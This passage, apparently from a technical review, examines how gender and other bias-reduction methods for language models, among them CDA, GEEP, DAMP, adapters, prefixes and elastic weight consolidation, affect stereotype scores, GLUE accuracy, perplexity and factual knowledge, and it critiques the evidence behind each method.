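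| Coefficient c | Best probability for "she" |
|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 0.100 |
| 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 0.01 | 0.108 |
| 0.1 | 0.173 |
| 1 | 0.500 |

Even the strongest penalty the team tried gives the original prediction only one eleventh of the weight. They did not try a coefficient of 1, which would make a balanced prediction the best one in this example. The penalty's effect also depends on the text it is applied to. In the lightly trained model of Marek and colleagues, the penalty that protected English was applied to text like the original. A penalty on the debiasing corpus does not directly protect predictions about other kinds of text.

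Llama responded differently from BERT. With the penalty, it failed to learn the associations in the swapped text, and its perplexity still rose from 19 to 40. The penalty therefore prevented the debiasing but not the forgetting. If the team used the same small coefficients as for BERT, the calculation above can't explain why Llama learned so little. Llama did start out more biased, with a stereotype score for gender of 71.8 before training, while Meade and colleagues measured about 60 for BERT.

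### Four hundred passes over the same text

The team blames the failure of both remedies on the swapping method. They argue that swapping pronouns is a crude way to teach fairness, because whether a sentence is stereotyped depends on its context, and that the method therefore needs a large dataset, which inevitably causes forgetting. But they found that 10,000 samples were enough. That is a very small corpus by the standards of this field, though the models were trained on it an extreme number of times.

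They trained for up to 400 epochs, or complete passes over the data, at a learning rate of 0.00005. With 10,000 samples, 400 epochs is 250,000 steps, compared with 2,000 for Meade and colleagues and 100,000 for Fatemi and colleagues. The learning rate was also five times that of Fatemi and colleagues, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was more than 12 times theirs. By the reasoning of Luo and colleagues, a steady push from the new text could therefore move the weights much further.

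The team deliberately trained heavily to make the trade-off visible. That is a reasonable way to show that forgetting can lower a stereotype score, but a weak basis for claiming that forgetting is unavoidable, since few developers would train on the same 10,000 samples 400 times. The useful figure for most developers is perplexity when the stereotype score first comes close to its target.

Model size also limits the conclusions. The team tested nothing larger than a billion weights because of the computing required. Chand and colleagues found that smaller models generally lost more of their LM score, although their four techniques did not include training on a debiasing corpus. Bethune and colleagues found the same pattern when models were trained further on ordinary text. Larger models may therefore lose less than Llama-3.2-1B did.

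### Stereotypes that return during task fine-tuning

An earlier study by the same group, *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* (2024), gives better evidence on the number of epochs. Liu, Afshari and colleagues debiased BERT-base and RoBERTa-base with CDA on news commentary for 150 epochs, then fine-tuned both on three tasks: sentence entailment, STS-B, and BiasBios, where the model predicts a person's profession from a short biography. Each figure is an average over three runs.

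| Model and task | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, debiased | Gender gap, original | Gender gap, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, entailment | 79.5% | 75.1% | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| BERT, STS-B | 50.7% | 47.3% | 0.197 | 0.184 |
| BERT, BiasBios | 72.2% | 66.8% | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| RoBERTa, entailment | 85.9% | 77.4% | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| RoBERTa, STS-B | 57.8% | 51.8% | 0.330 | 0.314 |
| RoBERTa, BiasBios | 69.1% | 64.7% | 0.030 | 0.018 |

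The gender gap measures how differently a model treats men and women on the task. For BiasBios, it is the difference between how often the model correctly identifies men's and women's professions. The STS-B figures are accuracies, so they can't be compared with the correlations that GLUE uses.

Debiasing lowered accuracy in all six cases, by 3.4 to 8.5 points. After the same number of epochs, RoBERTa lost 6.3 points on average and BERT lost 4.4. This modestly supports the idea that RoBERTa has less spare capacity, although BERT lost more on BiasBios.

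The team also debiased BERT for only 25 epochs and tested it on BiasBios. Its accuracy was 70.8%, 1.4 points below the original model's, and its gender gap was 0.015. Over the next 125 epochs, accuracy fell another 4.0 points and the gap narrowed by only 0.002. Most of the benefit therefore came before most of the damage, as in the two-weight example above. In RoBERTa's long run on profession sentences, however, most of the loss on GLUE came before most of the gain on Winogender.

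The 2024 study was mainly about a different kind of forgetting, in which task fine-tuning undoes the debiasing. Debiased BERT had a stereotype score of 53.20. After fine-tuning, the score rose to 54.53 with STS-B, 54.94 with entailment and 54.78 with BiasBios. The rises are small and all start from the same measurement, so if 53.20 was too low by chance, all three would look like a return of the stereotype.

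To see what controls the rise, Liu and colleagues varied the share of task sentences with female words from none to all, and the number of training examples from 100 to 10,000. Fine-tuned models scored about 55 at most, and the lowest scores were close to the debiased model's score before fine-tuning. Smaller training sets brought back less bias. The team therefore describes the debiased model's score as an approximate lower bound on the score after fine-tuning, if the task data contain stereotypes. They present this as an observation, without a proof.

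The group's 2025 results make both the bound and its explanation less certain. If training on gender-free news can lower a stereotype score, fine-tuning on a task might lower it too. In the 2024 study, fine-tuning the original BERT without debiasing lowered its score on two of three datasets. The team took this as a sign that the task data were less biased than BERT, but general forgetting could have the same effect. And if the debiased model scored 53.20 partly because its language ability had suffered, fine-tuning may have caused some of the later rise by repairing that ability.

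The team's remedy, ProSocialTuning, tries to protect the debiasing while the model learns a task. The team first measures how much each attention head contributes to stereotyped choices, before and after CDA, and counts the heads whose contribution fell as successfully debiased. During task fine-tuning, a penalty discourages changes to these heads' weights, and the penalty is stronger for heads that matter more to task performance.

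With the penalty, BERT's stereotype score rose only to 53.55 with STS-B and 53.96 with entailment. Accuracy was 0.4 to 1.3 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning of the debiased model, so the method did not recover the accuracy lost to CDA. With BiasBios, the stereotype score was almost the same with the penalty (54.67) as without it (54.78), but the gender gap on the task fell from 0.013 to 0.003. The team attributes the large effect on the gap to having chosen the heads using sentences about occupations, which BiasBios also tests.

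## Training only a small part of the model: new embeddings, adapters and prefixes

When RoBERTa was trained further on profession sentences, most of the drop in its GLUE score came from the further training itself, and swapping the gendered words added little. One way to limit the drop is to freeze the original weights and train only a small set of other parameters on the debiasing corpus. These can be new vectors for a few words (embeddings), small extra layers (adapters), or vectors that the model processes along with its input (prefixes). Average GLUE scores and perplexity usually worsen less this way, but the model can still do worse on grammar tests and lose factual knowledge.

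### GEEP: new vectors for 303 professions

A language model first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token of its input. Fatemi and colleagues designed GEEP (Gender Equality Prompt) to change only the embeddings for professions.

The base version of RoBERTa keeps its embeddings in a table with a row of 768 numbers for each token. GEEP adds 303 rows, one for each profession on a list that includes "nurse" and "surgeon", and fills them with random numbers. It then freezes all the original weights, including the old rows, and trains only the new rows on the same gender-swapped sentences, for the same 100,000 steps, as in the all-parameter run. Whenever a profession occurs, the model looks up its new row instead of the old one. It keeps using the new rows after this training, including during task fine-tuning. GEEP trains 303 × 768 = 232,704 numbers, about 0.2% of the model.

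| RoBERTa | CoLA | RTE | MRPC | STS-B | Other four tasks, average | GLUE average | Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.1 | 78.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 | 91.8 | 86.5 | 50.9 |
| All parameters trained | 38.9 | 60.2 | 88.8 | 88.3 | 91.4 | 80.2 | 57.3 |
| All parameters and new vectors trained | 39.3 | 61.0 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 91.4 | 80.4 | 58.6 |
| GEEP | 50.5 | 68.7 | 89.8 | 89.9 | 91.8 | 83.3 | 64.5 |
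| GEEP on unswapped text | 59.6 | 73.1 | 90.5 | 90.4 | 91.8 | 85.1 | not reported |

GEEP halves the loss on GLUE, from 6.3 points to 3.2. CoLA and RTE account for 90% of what remains.

The third row of the table is a control for the extra vectors. The team added the same 303 vectors but trained the whole model, and the average was 80.4, almost the same as without them. The benefit on GLUE therefore comes from freezing the other weights.

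The control also casts doubt on the team's explanation for GEEP's higher Winogender score. They argue that random new vectors carry no stereotypes, which gives the debiasing a better starting point. But the control model also started from random vectors and scored only 58.6.

GEEP compares even better on the timing of its gains and losses. At 20,000 steps it had a GLUE average of 85.9 and a Winogender score of 64.3. By then, 98% of its eventual Winogender gain had occurred, but only about a fifth of its eventual GLUE loss. The remaining 80,000 steps raised the Winogender score by 0.2 points and lowered the GLUE average by 2.6. Stopping early would have been well worthwhile for GEEP, whereas in the all-parameter run most of the loss came before most of the gain.

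The Winogender scores need the same caution as before, and with GEEP there is another reason to doubt them. The model has to choose between a profession and another noun to fill the blank, and RoBERTa normally uses a word's embedding both to read the word and to score it as a candidate. If the original model nearly always picked the same kind of noun, it would score about 50%, and new embeddings could raise that score by making the choices more balanced, without weakening any stereotype.

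On the more direct test with BERT, GEEP reduced the average gap between "he" and "she" from 0.44 to 0.13, while training all the parameters reduced it to 0.16. For "nurse", the gap went from about 0.7 in favour of "she" to 0.1 in favour of "he". A profession that isn't on the list keeps its old vector, so the stereotype presumably remains.

GEEP's advantage on GLUE is much smaller for BERT, and the paper reports GEEP's average inconsistently. The average is 82.8 in the text, which would be higher than the original BERT's 82.0, but 81.6 in the results table, where the eight task scores average 81.5. All-parameter training scored 81.3, so GEEP was ahead by about 0.2 points after 10,000 steps, although it scored lower on RTE and STS-B.

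### Why does CoLA still fall?

RoBERTa's CoLA score fell from 64.1 to 50.5 under GEEP, which is hard to explain. Converted to accuracy as before, that is a fall from about 85% to 79%, or some 60 more errors on the development set. Yet many CoLA sentences presumably mention none of the 303 professions. The GEEP model processes such sentences with exactly the same parameters as the original RoBERTa, so before task fine-tuning the two models give identical results on them.

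Fatemi and colleagues suggest that GEEP may lower GLUE scores because it discards profession vectors that RoBERTa learned from 160 GB of text and relearns them from a much smaller corpus. The trend during training is evidence against this conjecture. If the new vectors had too little training, GLUE scores should have risen as training went on, but they fell from 85.9 to 83.3.

The run on unswapped text gives firmer evidence, because it used the same sentences and the same number of new vectors. CoLA fell only to 59.6, so relearning the vectors lowered the score by 4.5 points and swapping the gendered words lowered it by another 9.1. In all-parameter training, swapping had lowered it by only 1.3.

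The reason swapping matters so much more under GEEP is also conjecture. Swapped text contains mismatches such as "John went to her house". Because GEEP freezes every other weight, training on these mismatches can change only the profession vectors. The vector for "nurse" might then come to indicate that pronouns in the sentence need not agree with anything, which would mislead the model when it has to judge grammar.

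Failed fine-tuning runs could also explain the drop, as with all-parameter training. A single failure would be enough here. If one of the five runs had scored 0 and the other four had averaged 63, the mean would be 50.4. The paper doesn't give the individual scores, which would settle this, or a separate CoLA score for sentences that mention a profession, which would also help.

### Adjusting the existing word vectors

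GEEP throws away what the model knew about each profession. A gentler option is to start from the existing vectors and move them as little as possible. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, did this for four sizes of GPT-2 with a method they call DAMP. (Yiran Liu, who led this work, is not the Liu who led the work on RoBERTa or the experiment with news text.)

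DAMP needs no debiasing corpus. For each occupation, GPT-2 generates 500 openings such as "The nurse said that", stopping where "he" and "she" are both likely next words. DAMP then adjusts the occupation's vector to bring the two probabilities closer together, while penalizing the squared distance from the original vector.

The team argues that bias comes partly from the word vectors and partly from the later layers, and that correcting only the vectors will not make the model worse. The perplexity results support the second claim for three of the four model sizes. Perplexity rose from 25.2 to 26.3 for the smallest model and by about 1% or less for the two largest, but it doubled from 18.5 to 36.9 for the medium model.

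One possible cause is that GPT-2 splits many words into pieces. "Jeweler" and "entertainer" share their last piece, so DAMP gives that piece the average of the two adjusted vectors. Every other word that contains the piece then changes too, whether or not it names an occupation. GEEP avoids this by giving each profession its own new vectors.

After DAMP, the smallest model's GLUE score rose from 73.01 to 73.13, while the medium model's fell from 76.93 to 76.78. These differences are too small to mean much. The 73.01 also matches the score Meade and colleagues had published for GPT-2, so the team may have copied it instead of running the original model under its own settings.

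The evidence of debiasing is also weak. The smallest model's stereotype score fell from 55.77 to 49.02 on the StereoSet items that involve both gender and occupation. The LM scores for the original and adjusted models are consistent with a test of only 57 items, and with so few, a fair model could easily score anywhere between 40 and 60.

### How adapters, prefixes and prompts work

Word vectors can only change how the model treats particular words. Three other methods add trainable numbers that affect every input.

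An adapter is a small network inserted into each layer. If H holds the model's internal values at that point, with one row of 768 numbers per token, the adapter replaces H with

H + f(H × W_down) × W_up

W_down compresses each row to a smaller size m, f is a simple non-linear function, and W_up expands the result back to 768 numbers. Training changes only W_down and W_up. If W_up is zero, the adapter has no effect.

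Prefix tuning acts on attention, the step in which each token collects information from the others. The model compares a query vector for one token with a key vector for every token, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and uses these to average the tokens' value vectors. Prefix tuning puts a few trainable keys P_K and values P_V in front of the real ones in every layer:

Attention(Q, [P_K ; K], [P_V ; V])

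Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and the semicolon means that one set is stacked on top of the other.

Prompt tuning adds trainable vectors P only to the input X, as if the text began with a few invented words:

input = [P ; X]

The frozen layers then process these vectors like any others. Despite its name, GEEP replaces the vectors of real words instead of adding invented ones.

### Perplexity after gender debiasing

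Xie and Lukasiewicz compared prefixes, prompts and adapters with training all the parameters of BERT and the smallest GPT-2. They trained each model with five seeds, making two passes over a fifth of a gender-swapped Wikipedia. The prefixes and prompts had a length of 16, and the adapters compressed each token's vector to 16 numbers.

| Model and method | Numbers trained | Stereotype score (gender) | LM score | Perplexity |
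|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | none | 60.28 | 84.17 | 5.2 |
| all parameters | 109.5 million | 56.43 | 84.22 | 5.5 |
| adapters | 304,320 | 56.04 | 84.97 | 4.9 |
| prefixes | 294,912 | 57.82 | 84.75 | 4.4 |
| prompts | 12,288 | 58.07 | 84.71 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2, original | none | 62.65 | 91.01 | 29.7 |
| all parameters | 124.4 million | 61.88 | 90.24 | 81.8 |
| adapters | 304,320 | 60.33 | 90.87 | 35.3 |
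| prefixes | 294,912 | 61.35 | 91.24 | 31.4 |
| prompts | 12,288 | 61.30 | 91.37 | 30.6 |

All-parameter training nearly tripled GPT-2's perplexity, while adapters raised it by 19% and prefixes by 6%. Perplexities were almost the same across the five seeds, so these differences are not due to chance. Adapters also lowered the stereotype score most in both models, and on CrowS-Pairs they brought it to about 52. Training a small part of GPT-2 thus debiased it at least as well as training all of it. The absolute gain is modest, though, since a score of 60.33 is still far from 50.

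The run that trained all of GPT-2's parameters nearly tripled its perplexity but lowered its LM score by less than one point. The difference is probably due to text length. The debiasing corpus and StereoSet both use single sentences, while the perplexity test used 992-token passages. The model may have become much worse at long passages and stayed about as good at short ones.

Most of the perplexity gap between all-parameter training and adapters disappears when the debiasing corpus resembles GPT-2's original training text. In a further experiment, Xie and Lukasiewicz trained all parameters on different corpora. Single Wikipedia sentences raised perplexity to 80.5, while the same sentences joined into passages of 1,024 tokens raised it only to 56.5 with the same seed. Passages from a public copy of the original training text raised it only to 38.3. Adapters scored between 33 and 35 on all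 three corpora. The 38.3 result may exaggerate the effect of the text's source, because the team used only 1% of that collection and the run may have been shorter.

Fatemi and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on sentences taken out of their source articles, and GPT-2's results make it more plausible that this format contributed to RoBERTa's large loss on GLUE.

The learning rate probably mattered as well. The team trained all of GPT-2's parameters at a rate of 0.00005 for gender and 0.000005 for race and religion, where perplexity rose from 32.7 to 41.8 and 45.5. The corpora also differed, so the comparison is rough. In each case the team chose the rate that gave the lowest loss on held-out text from the debiasing corpus, a criterion that favours learning the new text over keeping the old abilities.

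Freezing most of the model reduces computing by less than it reduces the number of trained parameters, because every training step still has to run through the whole network. Debiasing BERT took about six hours when training all its parameters and four to five when training only a small part of them.

### Frozen weights and lost facts

Xie and Lukasiewicz tested whether debiased models could still answer factual questions, using LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank questions from four sources. In a typical question, the blank is a person's birthplace. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the right answer was among the ten words BERT rated most likely.

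| Source of questions | Original BERT | All parameters | Adapters | Prefixes | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 28.7 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| T-REx | 56.9 | 53.7 | 51.7 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| ConceptNet | 38.8 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 37.4 | 36.6 |
| SQuAD | 44.6 | 47.2 | 44.3 | 46.6 | 46.9 |

Every method made BERT lose facts on three of the four datasets. The exception was SQuAD, which seems to have only about 305 questions, so the largest gain there was eight more correct answers. On T-REx and ConceptNet, adapters did more harm than training all the parameters, although they left every original weight unchanged. The team concludes that the methods that train only a small part of the model "largely maintain" factual knowledge, with losses of at most 6.8 points. But on Google-RE, a loss of 6.7 points equals nearly a quarter of the questions BERT had answered correctly before.

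GPT-2, by contrast, improved slightly on all four sets with adapters, and on three with all parameters trained. Xie and Lukasiewicz suggest that it picked up facts from Wikipedia. This is plausible because OpenAI had left Wikipedia out of GPT-2's training text, while BERT had already learned from it. All these figures come from a single run per method.

BERT can lose facts even when its original weights W are frozen, because its answers also depend on the added parameters φ. Training chooses φ to minimize the loss on the debiasing corpus, L_new(W, φ), but does not keep the loss on the original text, L_old(W, φ), low. The earlier analysis of forgetting therefore applies to φ as it does to ordinary weights. Training changes far fewer parameters, but each one can affect the whole model.

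With prefixes, the effect can be written out exactly. Because attention weights add up to 1, any weight that a token gives to the prefix comes at the expense of the real text:

new output = (1 − λ) × old output + λ × prefix output

Here λ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, which varies by token and is never exactly zero. If λ is 0.1, a token loses a tenth of the information it used to receive from the text at that step, and all later layers receive the altered result. An adapter also adds something to nearly every token's values, including those in sentences about chemistry or football. GEEP's effect is much more limited, since it changes nothing in a text without a listed profession.

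Freezing the original weights guarantees that the change can be undone, because removing the adapter, prefix or prompt restores the original model exactly, with all its facts. This matters less for a public model, because a developer who has trained all the parameters can download the original weights again. Freezing also saves storage, since a developer can keep one copy of the model and a small file for each kind of bias. *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (2023) presents easy switching between the original and debiased versions as one of the benefits of its adapters.

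### Adapters on GLUE

Xie and Lukasiewicz did not run GLUE, but they fine-tuned models on WinoBias, a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. The results show that methods that train few parameters can also learn less. On the harder sentences, BERT scored 69.5 with all parameters trained, 66.3 with adapters and 55.0 with prompts. The fine-tuning started from the original models, not the debiased ones, so these scores don't measure how much debiasing reduced performance.

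*Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models* (Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš, 2021) provides the GLUE evidence for adapters. Its method, ADELE, adds adapters with a bottleneck size of 48 to BERT-base, with 884,736 trainable parameters in total. It trains the adapters for two passes over a two-sided debiasing corpus of 105 million sentences, built from a third of Wikipedia and a collection of books. This corpus is unusually large and closely matches BERT's original training text.

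Lauscher and colleagues tested ADELE on only two GLUE tasks. The STS-B score rose from 88.78 to 88.93, and MNLI accuracy fell from 84.77% to 84.13%. On this evidence ADELE did little harm, but neither task is a sensitive test. RoBERTa lost only half a point on MNLI in the run that updated all its parameters and severely damaged its CoLA score. Lauscher and colleagues report no results for CoLA or RTE.

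The study also doesn't include a model of the same size as ADELE with all its parameters trained on the same corpus. It compares ADELE with the BERT Large models of Webster and colleagues, which are three times as big. It therefore can't show that adapters cause less forgetting than training all the parameters would have.

ADELE reduced the average difference from 1.33 to 0.39 on a test that compares how strongly BERT links professions to male and female words. On another test, which measures links between gender and science or art, it produced a significant association in the opposite direction. The order of the training data may have contributed, because the adapters learned from all the original sentences first and then from the swapped copies. The later part of each pass would then resemble one-sided CDA, which Webster and colleagues found can overcorrect.

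Task fine-tuning removed much of the debiasing, an effect Lauscher and colleagues call fairness forgetting. They tested for it with sentence pairs such as "A woman bought a car" and "A physician bought a car", where the correct answer is that neither sentence implies or contradicts the other. ADELE was much fairer than ordinary BERT on these pairs after fine-tuning on 10,000 MNLI examples, but most of the difference had gone after 25,000.

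Freezing both BERT and the debiasing adapters, then training a second set of adapters for the task, largely prevented this. The share of pairs that the model answered correctly rose from 12.7% to 55.7%, but MNLI accuracy fell to 81.30%, about three points below ordinary fine-tuning. Without a run that uses task adapters on the original BERT, it is unclear how much of this drop comes from the debiasing and how much from training so few parameters on the task.

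Several later methods also freeze the debiasing part while the model learns a task. *PEFTDebias* (Agarwal, Veerubhotla and Bansal, 2023) does this with several kinds of small trainable modules. *MAFIA* (2024) trains one ADELE-style adapter for each kind of bias and combines them with a task adapter. ADELE is still in use, and *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package of fairness methods, includes it.

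Trainable prompts have been tested on RTE, a small task of the kind missing from ADELE's tests. *ADEPT* (2022) debiases the large version of BERT by training a prompt with its own debiasing criterion while keeping the model's weights frozen. RTE went from 69.3 to 69.7 and MRPC from 83.1 to 84.6, while an earlier debiasing method, DPCE, lowered them to 61.0 and 70.3. Fine-tuning the model itself with ADEPT's criterion gave 69.0 and 83.6, also close to the original scores, so the training objective seems to explain more of the difference between ADEPT and DPCE than freezing does.

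### Unfreezing a few of the original weights

In *Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Gira, Zhang and Lee (2022) tested several versions of their method. In the smallest, they froze almost all of GPT-2 and continued training a few of its existing weights. One version trained only the layer-norm weights, which rescale and shift the values passed between layers. These number about 38,000, or 0.03% of the model. Another version also trained the vectors that encode each token's position, for a total of 0.66%.

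The training set had only 3,680 sentences, taken from WinoBias and CrowS-Pairs. The team used both the stereotyped and the less stereotyped sentence from each CrowS-Pairs pair. They then tested the models on StereoSet and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Weights trained | Share of model | LM score | Stereotype score, all groups | Stereotype score, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 91.11 | 61.93 | 62.67 |
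| Layer norm | 0.03% | 92.32 | 61.24 | 60.07 |
| Layer norm and positions | 0.66% | 92.31 | 61.04 | 60.34 |
| Layer norm, positions and word vectors | 31.68% | 90.18 | 60.89 | 64.71 |
| All | 100% | 91.22 | 61.41 | 61.47 |

Training 0.03% of the weights lowered the gender score by 2.6 points, more than training all of them. Training the word vectors as well made the gender score worse than in the original model. This is consistent with GEEP and DAMP, which change only the vectors of occupation words and use far more text or a direct target for "he" and "she".

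The experiment hardly tests the team's conclusion that the method is resilient to catastrophic forgetting. The fully trained model's LM score did not fall either, so by this measure there was no forgetting to prevent. The team ran neither GLUE nor a perplexity test.

The published samples of generated text suggest damage that the LM score does not capture. When Gira and colleagues gave the layer-norm-and-positions model an opening about Bibles, its output described them as very bad, followed by "The white woman was wearing a black veil". The layer-norm model followed a remark about the economy of Bangladesh with one about a Muslim person. These abrupt turns to people's race and religion resemble the training sentences and do not appear in the samples from the original GPT-2. The samples are few, but they show why a model trained on a small, unusual corpus needs a test of ordinary writing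 even if nearly all of its weights are frozen.

### Race, religion and other languages

The small methods work less well for race and religion than for gender. Xie and Lukasiewicz found that their original settings were too small to have an effect on race or religion, and the results were still poor after they increased the adapters to as much as 6.5% of BERT's size. Adapters worsened BERT's StereoSet score for race from 57.03 to 59.10. On the religion part of CrowS-Pairs, BERT's score worsened from 62.86 to 68.00 with adapters and to 83.05 with prompts. In three of eight combinations of model, bias and test, none of the small methods produced a significant improvement.

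Freezing is probably not the cause, because training all parameters also worsened BERT's scores on both religion tests and on StereoSet's race items. The team points to the word lists for race and religion, which are shorter than the gender list and contain more ambiguous words. GPT-2's LM score also fell more than it did with gender. With larger adapters for race, it dropped from 91.01 to 89.01, slightly below the score with all parameters trained.

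Lauscher and colleagues tested whether gender debiasing carries over from one language to another by training adapters for multilingual BERT on swapped English text alone. On the profession test, the average difference fell from 0.81 to 0.30 in English and from 1.10 to 0.67 in German. Results were mixed on a word association test in six languages other than English.

*Multiple-Debias* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains on several languages at once. The researchers swapped words for gender, race and religion in Wikipedia text in English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. They used the resulting text to train multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, updating either all parameters or only adapters, prefixes or prompts. They then added Self-Debias, which adjusts the output probabilities without further training. The table shows the models' distance from the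 ideal CrowS-Pairs score of 50, averaged over the four non-English languages, so lower is better.

| Model and bias | Original | All parameters | Adapters | Prefixes | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT, gender | 4.71 | 2.66 | 3.85 | 3.06 | 2.24 |
| Multilingual BERT, race | 7.02 | 5.32 | 7.44 | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| Multilingual BERT, religion | 16.08 | 14.18 | 15.24 | 17.54 | 15.86 |
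| XLM-R, gender | 6.96 | 2.49 | 2.02 | 4.58 | 5.70 |
| XLM-R, race | 7.84 | 12.43 | 7.42 | 10.14 | 5.93 |
| XLM-R, religion | 15.64 | 5.19 | 7.68 | 5.98 | 9.74 |

Training all the parameters did best in three of the six cases, and one of the small methods did best in the other three. Many of the differences could be noise, because the team trained each model with a single seed. Most of the Chinese scores for gender and race also differ by multiples of 0.83 points, which suggests a test of only about 120 pairs.

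In Spanish and German, swapping only the listed words can also leave articles and adjectives in the wrong gender. This may be why ordinary CDA without the other steps moved multilingual BERT's Spanish gender score further from the ideal, from 4.26 points away to 22.81.

Liang and colleagues write that training a small part of the model makes it fairer "with minimal impact on performance", but they measured only bias. Their study extends the evidence on debiasing to more languages without showing whether the models forgot anything. A version of GLUE or a perplexity test in each language would be especially useful, since training that helps in one language could make the model worse in another.

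## Weight penalties, replay, small debiasing sets and later repair

Freezing most of a model to protect its old abilities fixes the weights that matter little to them along with those that matter a lot. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) lets every weight change but penalizes changes to the weights most important to those abilities. Replay keeps some of the original training text in the training mix. Other methods shrink the debiasing phase, move it into task fine-tuning, or repair the model afterwards. Researchers have tested EWC, replay and later repair mostly on training other than debiasing, so those results apply to debiasing only by analogy.

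### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived EWC by asking which weights w are most probable given both the old data A and the new data B. If the two datasets are independent, Bayes' rule gives

log p(w | A, B) = log p(B | w) + log p(w | A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is the loss on the new data with its sign reversed, and the last does not depend on the weights. Everything that the old data contribute is therefore in the middle term. Nobody can compute that term exactly for a large network, so the team approximated it with a bell curve centred on the old weights w*, with a separate width for each weight. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, so finding the most probable weights means minimizing

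L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

The coefficient λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how important weight i is to that task. It is the squared gradient of the log-probability of each answer with respect to weight i, averaged over old examples. Near a minimum, this average approximates the curvature of the old loss. EWC therefore adds to the new loss a quadratic approximation of the old one that omits the terms linking different weights.

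In the earlier example with two weights, the old loss has curvatures of 4 and 0.04, so EWC minimizes

½(a + b − 2)² + (λ/2)(4a² + 0.04b²)

At the minimum 4a equals 0.04b, so b is a hundred times as large as a.

| λ | a | b | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.02 |
| close to 0 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 1.90 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.42 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
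| 100 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.27 | 0.00 |

Even a tiny penalty cuts the damage from 2.02 to 0.08, because many pairs of weights fit the new data perfectly and the penalty selects the pair that does the least damage. A penalty that treats both weights alike can't select that pair, because it keeps a and b equal. Holding the old loss to 0.08 would then leave the new loss at about 1.3, down from 2.0 at the start.

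However, a tiny penalty takes a long time to work. With λ = 0.01 and the earlier learning rate of 0.1, the weights first move quickly towards (1, 1), and the old loss rises to about 1.8. The weights then move slowly towards (0.02, 1.98), and the old loss takes about 1,500 steps to fall to 0.08. With λ = 1, the old loss never exceeds 0.2. A short run therefore needs a stronger penalty.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, then the same digits with their pixels scrambled in a new fixed order, and then in another. Without a penalty, the network forgot the earlier orders. When they penalized changes to every weight equally, it forgot less but could not learn the new order properly. With EWC, it forgot less and still learned the new order. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed in a replication with the same title that EWC greatly reduces forgetting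 on tasks of this kind and slightly hampers new learning.

The original text contains the stereotype that debiasing is meant to remove, so F is also high for the weights that make "she" likely after "nurse". Estimating F from sentences without gendered words might partly avoid this, but weights that also support general language ability would still be hard to change.

### Correcting shortcuts in fact-checking models

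Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, tested EWC on a dataset shortcut rather than a social bias such as a gender stereotype. In the FEVER dataset, a model must judge whether a Wikipedia passage supports a claim, refutes it or does neither, but models learn to guess the answer from the claim's wording alone. The remedy resembles debiasing because it trains a finished model further on a small corrective set.

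The set had about 700 examples for training and a similar number for testing. Each claim appeared once with a passage that supported it and once with a passage that refuted it, so a model could not predict the correct answer from the claim alone. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

| Training | BERT, FEVER | BERT, corrective test | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, corrective test |
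|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.9 | 74.8 | 88.1 | 78.3 |
| Further training | 78.8 | 87.1 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| With an equal penalty | 79.9 | 86.7 | 83.1 | 91.0 |
| With EWC | 82.2 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 89.6 |
| Both sets merged from the start | 86.9 | 79.2 | 88.1 | 87.0 |

EWC prevented 42% of BERT's loss on FEVER and 47% of RoBERTa's, but reduced their gains on the corrective test by 16% and 11%. The equal penalty prevented only 11 to 13% of the loss. Thorne and Vlachos chose λ for accuracy on the corrective examples, so the settings did not favour retention. When they varied the settings, EWC still led to less forgetting for the same gain.

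Some of this forgetting may not resemble what happens in debiasing, because the corrective set had no examples with the answer "not enough information" and the models may simply have stopped giving it. In another test, every new example had the answer "contradiction", and ESIM, an older type of network, fell to just above chance on MultiNLI, the dataset behind GLUE's MNLI task. When the same network was trained further on number problems with a better mix of answers, its MultiNLI score fell only from 77.9% to 75.4%, or to 76.8% with EWC.

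The last row of the table strongly supports keeping the original data. Merging the two sets caused no measurable forgetting, and RoBERTa still achieved over two thirds of its gain from further training. BERT achieved little more than a third of its own, probably because the corrective examples were less than 1% of the merged set.

### Weight penalties in further pre-training

Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, used EWC in a setting closer to second-phase pre-training. They trained all two billion weights of Gemma2, a Google model, to predict words in Lithuanian web text. They did not have the original training data, so they estimated F from MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

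Without the penalty, the model's average accuracy in English fell sharply. With a suitable penalty, it kept its English ability on all seven benchmarks and improved on five of them in Lithuanian. It could still solve school mathematics problems only when λ was above a million. At the highest λ, a trillion, the model hardly changed.

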